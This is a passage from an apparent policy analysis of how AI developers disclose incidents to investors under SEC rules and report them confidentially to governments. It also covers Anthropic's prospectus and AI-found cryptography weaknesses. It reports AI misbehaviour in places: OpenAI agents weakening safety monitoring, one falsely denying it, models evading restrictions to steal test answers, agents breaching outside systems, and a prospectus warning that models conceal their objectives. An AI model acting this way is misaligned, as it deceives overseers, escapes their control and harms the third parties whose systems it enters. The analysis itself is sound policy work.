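Whether an incident is material also depends on the company's size. For the $500 billion developer in the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing $100 billion was an expected loss of $2 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. For a hypothetical developer worth $1.5 trillion, the same $2 billion is about 0.13%. A large company's share price can move that much in an ordinary hour of trading, so a finance department might conclude that the incident was immaterial.

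That conclusion would be premature, partly because first estimates of a loss tend to be incomplete. The $100 billion might cover lost sales but not damage to the company's reputation or the cost of new regulation. Suppose the incident also created a 5% chance of new rules that would reduce the company's value by $400 billion. That would add $20 billion to the expected loss, for a total of $22 billion, or about 1.5% of the company's value. Most of that total would depend on how legislators react, which the company's engineers are poorly placed to predict.

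An incident may also reveal a weakness that will cause more incidents. If a developer has ten such incidents in a year, each with an independent 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, the chance of at least one such loss is about 18%. An investor would want to know about the weakness, even if each incident looked minor on its own.

A company cannot dismiss a catastrophic risk on the basis of its expected cost alone. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a certain loss of $1.5 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole company have the same expected cost to shareholders, but many investors would consider the second more important.

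Even a generous reading of materiality leaves out most of a very large public harm, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose an incident creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $15 trillion. The expected harm to the public is $1.5 billion. The most that shareholders could lose is the company's whole value of $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $150 million, or 0.01% of that value. At least nine-tenths of the expected harm would fall on people whose losses do not count. (An investor who owned shares in every large company would suffer through the others as well, but the legal test concerns a decision about one company's securities.)

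Investors cannot learn about specific incidents from a general risk warning. Anthropic tells prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Investors who have read that know such an outcome is possible, but not whether the company recently came close to one.

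Conversely, a leak can be material without endangering anyone outside the company. According to the OECD entry, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code through a packaging error and exposed internal plans. If plans leaked this way showed that a listed developer's next model was six months late, the news could be plainly material.

### Do public harms return to the company?

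One defence of the investor test is that a company that seriously harms the public usually suffers financially too, because victims sue, customers leave and legislators impose new rules. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. By 30 September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). After the three Claude incidents, members of Congress wrote a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, calling for hearings, a full investigation into Anthropic's culpability and federal guardrails. Senators were considering a bill that would require developers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm.

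A listed developer would have to include these possible costs when it assessed materiality. If they were large and likely enough, it would have to treat the incident as material even though all the direct damage was at another company. Even if the incident fell outside Item 1.05, the developer would still have to disclose a material lawsuit in its periodic reports, but the next one might be weeks or months away.

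The costs of an incident reach the developer slowly, and some never do. News of the lawsuit against OpenAI appeared ten weeks after the company admitted its part in the breach. The SEC's rule requires a company to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, so it has to guess what judges and legislators will do. Kovacs reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. While that question remains open, a board could honestly make a low estimate of the cost of a serious attack.

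Victims cannot sue a developer if they do not know that its model harmed them. A company should not count the chance that an incident will go unnoticed when it assesses materiality, because the legal test concerns what a reasonable investor would think of the fact if told. But the managers who estimate the likelihood of a lawsuit may be the only people who know about the harm, and this probably sometimes affects their estimate.

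Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. This gives them a reason to disclose a danger even if it would cost stockholders little. It does not change what "material" means in securities law or determine whether the directors should first warn the public or call a government.

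## What have AI companies told investors so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic were private for most of 2026, so the SEC's incident-reporting rules did not apply to them. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. If outsiders entered its business systems again, as Cathedral's agents did in October, the company would now have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the intrusion was material.

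### Which developers are listed

The table shows where some leading developers stood in late 2026.

| Developer | Where its shares trade | Where investors would read about a material incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | United States | Form 8-K |
| Anthropic | United States, since November 2026 | Form 8-K |
| xAI | United States, through its owner SpaceX, since June 2026 | SpaceX's Form 8-K |
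| Alibaba, Baidu | Hong Kong and the United States | Hong Kong announcement and Form 6-K |
| Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax | Hong Kong | Hong Kong announcement |
| OpenAI | Private, with an offering in preparation in September 2026 | No securities filing of its own |

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes SpaceX as the owner of xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's shareholders also own its rocket and satellite businesses, so they would probably lose a smaller share of their investment if someone stole Grok's weights than Anthropic's shareholders would if someone stole Claude's. Alphabet and Microsoft also have large businesses besides AI models. Because a company judges materiality against its whole business, Anthropic is more likely than any of these three to have to report a given theft.

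OpenAI may follow. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named two law firms working on its listing.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors, to the SEC. It published the document on 26 October, so SEC staff had a version almost five months before investors did. The staff reviewed whether the document told investors what they needed to know, not whether the company's models were safe.

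About 94 of the roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to Fortune reporter Nolan. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If the models misbehaved, they could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It warned that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

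Some of the wording describes things that have already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic conceding that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and stating that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The SEC accused Unisys of calling a real danger hypothetical, and this wording protects Anthropic from the same accusation. But investors cannot tell from these sentences which safeguards failed, when, or with what result.

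Critics and the press disagreed about how frank the document was. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company about to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. The main sentence on the subject does begin "Concerns have been raised", and attributes them to people inside and outside the company. It gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Under the test in *Basic*, even the lower figure would make the danger material to any shareholder. But Amodei's estimate was already public, so repeating it would have added little to the total mix of information.

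Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. His description is fair, but his complaint is about the law, because the company wrote the document for people deciding whether to buy its shares.

The prospectus also covers Anthropic's dispute with the US government. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic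 warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. If Anthropic needed a national-security delay, it would have to ask the Justice Department, which also represents federal agencies in court.

### Safety news in a share offering

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its registration statement that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. The company meets the threshold if it either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had based its conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

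A company is liable for required facts missing from its registration statement, so it has a strong reason to add important news, including safety news, before it sells the shares. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before trading began.

The news was also relevant to the share price. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor might therefore take the announcement as evidence that the plan was working, even if a safety researcher took it as a warning that AI development could become harder to control.

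Any government that Anthropic had not told in advance would have learned of the announcement no earlier than the stock market did. The announcement was about an expectation, so it probably did not require anyone to act within hours. An announcement that a model had escaped the company's control would be more urgent.

A company is under less pressure to publish such news once its offering is over. It doesn't have to update its old prospectus, and Form 8-K has no item for crossing a safety threshold. If Anthropic crossed another threshold in January, it might not have to tell investors until its next periodic report, and perhaps not even then.

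### Do companies warn about the right dangers?

Warnings about AI have become common in company filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 filings, but many of the warnings were generic.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm that later occurred. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, sort both the incidents and the passages about AI in the companies' risk factors into 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities,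 discrimination and disinformation.

For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings had mentioned that type of risk beforehand. They then checked whether its next periodic filing mentioned that type of risk, or whether the company had reported the specific incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings mentioned that type of risk both before and after. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no matching type of risk either before or after.

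The researchers could make both checks for 1,901 incidents. Most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC.

| | Company had disclosed the type of risk before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose it afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the incidents, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. This average includes many older incidents, and companies have since begun to warn about more types of risk. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

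Companies' filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of social system harms, which include disinformation and excessive concentrations of power. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance about 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

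Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. The victims of a faulty driver-assistance system can sue its maker, but disinformation harms the public at large, so few individuals have a claim. This fits the worry that materiality law leaves out most harm to the public. But the researchers could not observe what the harms cost the companies, so they cannot tell whether companies stayed silent because a harm cost them little or because they failed to disclose a cost.

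The 2% figure is less alarming for AI emergencies than it looks, because a stolen model or a break-in by an agent would not usually count as a social system harm. Either would probably count as a security vulnerability or cyberattack, and companies had disclosed those types of risk in roughly 60% to 70% of incidents. But these disclosures only warn that an attack could happen, so investors cannot learn from them whether one later did.

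### How often companies report the incident itself

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. They reported 27 of these in current reports such as Form 8-K and the other six in annual or quarterly reports. In another 23 cases, the company revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

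A smaller study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), reached a similar figure by checking company filings for particular incidents. It covered 307 incidents from one of the same databases, involving 21 listed US companies. Chincholikar and Chawla searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident and classified the closest match they found.

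| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence of it | 3 |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general warnings were often a poor fit. Only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm involved.

The four incidents that companies specifically identified had mostly cost money or led to legal action. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors disclosed two incidents at Cruise, its self-driving car company, and reported a $478 million adjustment after one of them. Meta disclosed the fourth by naming a lawsuit. Companies specifically disclosed none of the 70 incidents in the sample that involved misinformation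 or harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

Companies disclosed only two of the 42 incidents that the researchers rated severe and four of the 215 they rated limited, either by mentioning the incident specifically or by reporting a legal consequence of it. With so few disclosures, the study could have missed quite a large difference in disclosure rates between the two groups.

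The researchers checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 incidents where they had found no specific disclosure, and found none they had missed. The three cases involving only legal consequences are less certain, because a second reader classified all of them differently. Depending on how those cases are classified, companies disclosed between five and seven incidents, including legal consequences.

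The two studies are not fully independent because they use the same database and cover many of the same companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the incidents in the smaller study, and those four plus Amazon account for 76% of the matched incidents in the larger one.

The larger study's result also depends on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. The share of incidents whose type companies never disclosed fell from 50% to 42% when they used seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% when they counted any warning about an AI harm as a match. The AI model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, so the choice of categories probably adds more uncertainty than the model's mistakes.

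Neither study shows that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial, particularly at companies as large as Alphabet. The databases also rely heavily on news reports, so the incidents were already public, which might explain why companies didn't disclose some of them to investors.

The developer with the stolen model, by contrast, knows about an incident that nobody else has reported. The studies cannot show how often companies keep such incidents secret, or how quickly they report the ones they judge material. They also leave out the private developers most relevant to AI emergencies. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and that Anthropic also ranks high among the private companies.

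### Does a general warning protect the share price?

Share prices fall less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, according to Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. This may be because investors had already allowed for the risk in the price, or because companies that disclose AI risks differ in other ways, such as being larger.

If the effect is real, companies benefit from adding broad warnings before anything goes wrong, which could make the warnings less useful over time. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research that found companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them.

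There is little evidence on how much AI incidents affect companies' share prices. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21%, after allowing for movements in the wider market, but it covers only five US companies, so one or two large falls could account for most of that average. Block found no average fall among large companies that reported cyberattacks under Item 1.05. A developer's managers therefore have little evidence for predicting how the market would respond to the theft of a model.

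### What OpenAI has published voluntarily

OpenAI has publicly reported many more of its own incidents than these studies suggest a listed company would. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. On 20 October, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

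If OpenAI had disclosed incidents at the 1.7% rate in the larger study, it would have disclosed about 0.3 of the 19 cases. The comparison is not fair, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many it left out. But securities law probably would not have required OpenAI to disclose many of these cases, because the SEC has no separate reporting requirement for AI incidents, although Strauss and colleagues have proposed one.

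OpenAI's voluntary reports were sometimes slow. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A listed company might have had to report a similar incident much sooner, or might have judged it immaterial and filed nothing.

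OpenAI might have published less if it had been listed. Its lawyers would have had more reason for caution, since shareholders could use each published case as evidence that the company knew about a weakness when it made a reassuring statement. A listed company that publishes some incidents also has to avoid suggesting that the list is complete, which could lead it to publish more or to stop publishing the list.

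Anthropic's disclosures before its listing offer some evidence of how going public affects a developer's openness. It disclosed its three Claude incidents on 30 July, two months after submitting the draft registration statement, and in August it published the report that raised its rating of the risk from its models. Preparing to list evidently did not stop it from publishing bad news, but a company about to sell shares has a particular reason to be open because it is liable for its prospectus. Anthropic's disclosures in 2027 will be better evidence, because it will have no offering to protect and its share price can fall on the day of a disclosure.

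## How can AI companies warn governments in confidence?

A company that privately tells a government about an incident has to consider who else might read the report. A journalist could request it under a public-records law, a regulator could use it as evidence against the company, and shareholders who sue could demand a copy. How well the law protects the report depends on which office receives it and under which statute.

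Reporting an incident to any of these offices, like calling the FBI, neither makes the incident material nor removes a duty to disclose it. But the report may later be evidence of what the company knew at the time.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Exempt from public-records requests? | May regulators use it against the company? | Can it reach the SEC or private litigants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
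| CIRCIA (US cyber incidents) | A substantial cyber incident, once the final rule is in force, or the company's choice | Yes | Not if the report is their only source | The SEC might see it, but litigants cannot obtain it |
| 2015 information-sharing act (US), while in force | The company's choice to share technical details of a threat | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | The SEC might see it, and litigants may seek the company's copy |
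| State AI laws | A narrowly defined "critical safety incident" | Yes in California | Yes in California | California may pass it to federal agencies, and litigants may seek the company's copy |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | Partly | Yes | The SEC only under a confidentiality agreement, but litigants may seek the company's copy |
| Government AI institutes | The company's choice, or a contract | Usually, as confidential business information | No general ban | Both are possible |

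### Cyber incidents at critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects a report better than any other channel in the table. It directs CISA to write a rule requiring companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. This duty begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. The act gives voluntary reports the same protection.

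The draft would probably cover a large AI developer as part of the information technology sector, and the theft of its weights would be a substantial loss of confidentiality. In the earlier example, the developer could see from its logs by Wednesday that most of the files had been taken. Its CIRCIA report would therefore be due on Saturday, five days before its public filing.

CIRCIA exempts the report from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, and from its state equivalents. It also forbids federal, state and local authorities to regulate or punish a company using information that they obtained solely through the report. CISA may pass reports to other agencies, so the SEC might learn of the theft this way, but it would have to establish the facts from another source before bringing a case. (An agency can escape this restriction if it expressly accepts CIRCIA reports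 in place of its own. The SEC does not accept one in place of a Form 8-K.)

Private litigants can make even less use of the report, because no court or regulator may admit it as evidence or order the company to hand it over. The same protection covers drafts and notes that the company created solely to prepare the report.

The words "sole purpose" leave many records unprotected. Suppose an engineer writes on Wednesday that the thief probably has a complete copy. Shareholders could not obtain that sentence if it appeared only in a draft of the CIRCIA report, but if the engineer also emailed it to the board, shareholders could probably obtain the email unless it was protected as legal advice. They could obtain the server logs in either case, because the company did not create those for the report.

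If a company fails to make a required report, CISA can subpoena the information and may then pass the answers to a regulator or the Justice Department for use in an enforcement case. Once the duty to report is in force, a developer that expects the theft to become known anyway is therefore safer if it reports early.

### Sharing technical details of a threat

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods, a security vulnerability or a description of what the attacker took. The developer could use it to tell the government which weakness the thief had exploited. The act would not protect some other information the developer might want to discuss, such as its estimate of how the theft would affect next year's sales.

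Information shared under the act is exempt from public-records requests. Governments may use it to respond to a threat of death or serious economic harm, or to prosecute certain crimes, but not to regulate the company's lawful activities. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing the information. For most reports to the federal government, the protection from lawsuits applies only if the company uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, so a first call to the FBI might not qualify.

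Unlike CIRCIA, the 2015 act does not forbid courts to order disclosure, so a shareholder who sued over the theft could ask for a copy of the company's warning to CISA. The shareholder could not sue the company for having given the warning. A company that gives its lawyers' analysis to a government normally loses the right to keep that analysis from opponents in court, but both acts remove this risk for information shared under them.

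Congress wrote the act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks that autumn and has since depended on short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The act protects a company that shares an indicator after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Information that a company shared while the act was in force stays protected after it expires.

### State AI laws

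Three state AI laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer in the example would have had nothing to report under these laws on Thursday, when its SEC filing was due, because the thief had only copied some files.

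The fourth category does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions to steal test answers. This might count as deception, or the models might just have used every available means to complete the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little.

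OpenAI's two cases of agents weakening its monitoring fit the category slightly better, because one involved a false denial outside any test designed to provoke it. But OpenAI would still have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

A developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce that information, so a law should not require the company to have it before reporting. This is a strong objection, particularly for theft, where the harm may come months later or in another country. A wider definition would send state offices many more minor reports, but it would add little work for companies, because these laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

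California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Its Office of Emergency Services receives them and may send them to the federal government. The reporting law does not stop other agencies, including the SEC, from using what they read. It also does not protect companies from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the public filing could easily come first. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

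A state office may also be the wrong recipient. Some state laws limit how far officials can share information from companies' assessments of their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government would lead the response to any serious threat to national security. The limits protect the company's secrets, but they could leave an important warning with an office that has no power to act on it.

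### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. As with the American state laws, a theft that has not yet hurt anyone fits this definition poorly.

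The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, fills part of this gap. Under the code, the theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and signatories agree to send a first report within five days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused. If the developer had signed and had learned of the theft on Wednesday, the AI Office would hear of it by the following Monday, three days before investors did.

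Article 78 of the act requires the officials who receive a report to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This protection is weaker than the American exemptions, because EU law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold commercial secrets only if there is no overriding public interest in releasing them. The AI Office also enforces these duties, so a company reports its failure to the authority that could fine it.

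Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, since the AI Office may soon hold information that American officials need. The provision covers "regulatory authorities" in general, so the SEC could also receive a report under a broad enough agreement. A careful agreement would name the agencies that may receive reports and what they may use them for, but an American court could still order the developer to produce its own copy.

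### Government AI institutes

A developer can also call the people in government who know most about its models. In the United States that is often the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models and works with their developers, and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute. Neither regulates AI companies. A company can tell them about a danger that no reporting law covers, such as a model's unexpected skill at designing pathogens.

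This freedom comes with less legal protection. An American company would rely mainly on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least when a company keeps the information private in practice and the government has promised to do the same, so a developer should get that promise in writing before sending anything. Federal employees commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without legal authority. But no general rule stops CAISI from telling the SEC about a conversation, and shareholders can seek the company's notes of it.

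The lack of protection against waiver may be the more damaging gap. If the developer emails CAISI its lawyers' memo on whether the theft is material, most federal courts would hold that the developer can no longer withhold the memo from shareholders. Sending only the technical findings would be wiser, and those are what CAISI would find useful.

Companies also have political reasons to use this channel. On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) A voluntary commitment gives a report no legal protection, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel some pressure to report.

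### The cryptography warnings of 2026

In the most important known case of private contact, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said they had found them "in recent months", had "promptly reported" them to the government, and had since consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

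*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published a day later, gives the fullest account of the private stage. VandeHei reports that the administration and the leading developers had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and communications-security agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei names no sources for these details. The companies' statement supports his account of private reports and joint planning, but does not mention a pause.

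By late November, rumours were spreading that AI could soon break common forms of encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had shared the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing. According to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), the cryptographers called the scale of the new attack "galactic" because it would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical.

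The NSA issued its official warning on Wednesday 2 December, urging the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". According to VandeHei, the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

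At first, outsiders could not tell which discoveries the government meant. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency had named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research, but they noted that the NSA had left the lattice-based standards unchanged. On Saturday, the companies confirmed that the government had meant the unpublished weaknesses and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers.

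Even then, the government's own advice had already begun to reveal the secret. The NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had broken them. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the choice of methods that the hidden discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Another expert, Bruce Schneier, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the two main families of web encryption were affected. As Soghoian understands it, others who know the details have promised to keep them secret. A public-records exemption can keep journalists from obtaining a report, but it can't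 stop experts from inferring its contents from what officials tell people to do.

None of the reporting duties in the table clearly required these warnings. No intruder had entered the companies' systems, no model had deceived its developer and nobody had been hurt. The weaknesses might count as security vulnerabilities under the 2015 act, which would protect the reports if the companies made them through the right channel while the act was in force. The joint statement does not indicate which protection, if any, the companies relied on, and they may simply have trusted the officials they warned.

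Item 1.05 did not apply either, although Alphabet and Anthropic were both listed by the time of the NSA's warning. A mathematical discovery is not a cybersecurity incident, which is also why no CIRCIA report would have been due. Neither company therefore needed a national-security delay under Item 1.05 to keep the discovery confidential.

Investors cared about the subject. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and had fallen into the $70s before the rumours took hold. They reached $107 on 30 November, according to *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026). The government confirmed that an unpublished discovery existed only two days later. Several things were moving the price, including a Reuters report that Anthropic was about to announce something about encryption. Later in the week, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply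 and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Someone who sold Anthropic's shares in the $70s might now ask what the company already knew. The discovery dates are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic found the weaknesses before it sold its shares to the public, although VandeHei's account suggests that it was at least discussing the subject with officials by then. After *Macquarie*, a shareholder suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to identify a statement by Anthropic about its models or about encryption that was misleading without the undisclosed fact. The shareholder would then ask the court for the company's reports to the NSA, with their dates.

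## Would the public hear of an AI emergency before governments could coordinate?

A listed developer that calls the FBI on the day it discovers an incident gives the US government at least four business days before any Item 1.05 report is due. Other governments may get much less time, because they learn of the incident only when the US government or the developer contacts them. A leak can make the incident public before any deadline.

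The table gives hypothetical dates for three emergencies. In each, the developer makes its discovery on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Step | Theft of model weights | Unpatched flaw found by AI | Agent loose in other companies' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Mon 1 March, to the FBI | Tue 2 March, to the software's maintainers and CISA | Mon 1 March, to CISA, and Tue 2 March, to the companies |
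| Contact between governments | Tue 9 March, US and the Netherlands | Mon 8 March, US and allied cyber agencies | Wed 3 March, US, Germany, India and Australia |
| Materiality determination | Fri 5 March | Mon 15 March, by an insurer that attackers entered | Wed 3 March, by an American victim, and Tue 9 March, by the developer |
| Delay request | Fri 5 March | Mon 15 March | Wed 3 March and Tue 9 March |
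| Filing deadline | Thu 11 March | Fri 19 March | Tue 9 March and Mon 15 March |

### The stolen weights

The FBI hears of the theft ten days before the developer's report is due. Investigators need eight days to trace the files to the server in Rotterdam, so the Dutch police learn of the server on Tuesday 9 March. If the police need a week to prepare a raid, they will be ready on Tuesday 16 March, five days after the report is due. If the server had been in Virginia, the FBI might have seized it before the deadline without needing the report delayed.

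The developer asks for a delay on Friday 5 March. If the Attorney General agrees and notifies the SEC in writing on Wednesday 10 March, the delay can last until 10 April and the Dutch police can prepare in secret. If the notice reaches the SEC on Friday 12 March, it is a day too late. AT&T and F5 disclosed the dates of the Justice Department's findings but not the dates of any requests for delay, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the department usually decides.

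The developer's judgment affects the date about as much as the Attorney General's. If the developer had judged the theft to be material on the Monday, its report would have been due on Friday 5 March, before anyone had found the server. If it had taken 30 days to decide, which is the least F5 can have taken, the report would have been due on Tuesday 6 April. Those deadlines are 32 days apart, slightly more than the longest first delay the Attorney General can grant. The developer cannot lawfully stretch its assessment to help the police, but an honest, slow assessment would give them the same extra time.

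### The unpatched flaw

Suppose instead that the developer's model finds a flaw in a program that millions of web servers run. Nobody has broken into anything, so the developer has nothing to report under Item 1.05. It can privately warn the program's maintainers and CISA and help them prepare a patch for Wednesday 31 March. CISA has more than three weeks to plan with allied agencies.

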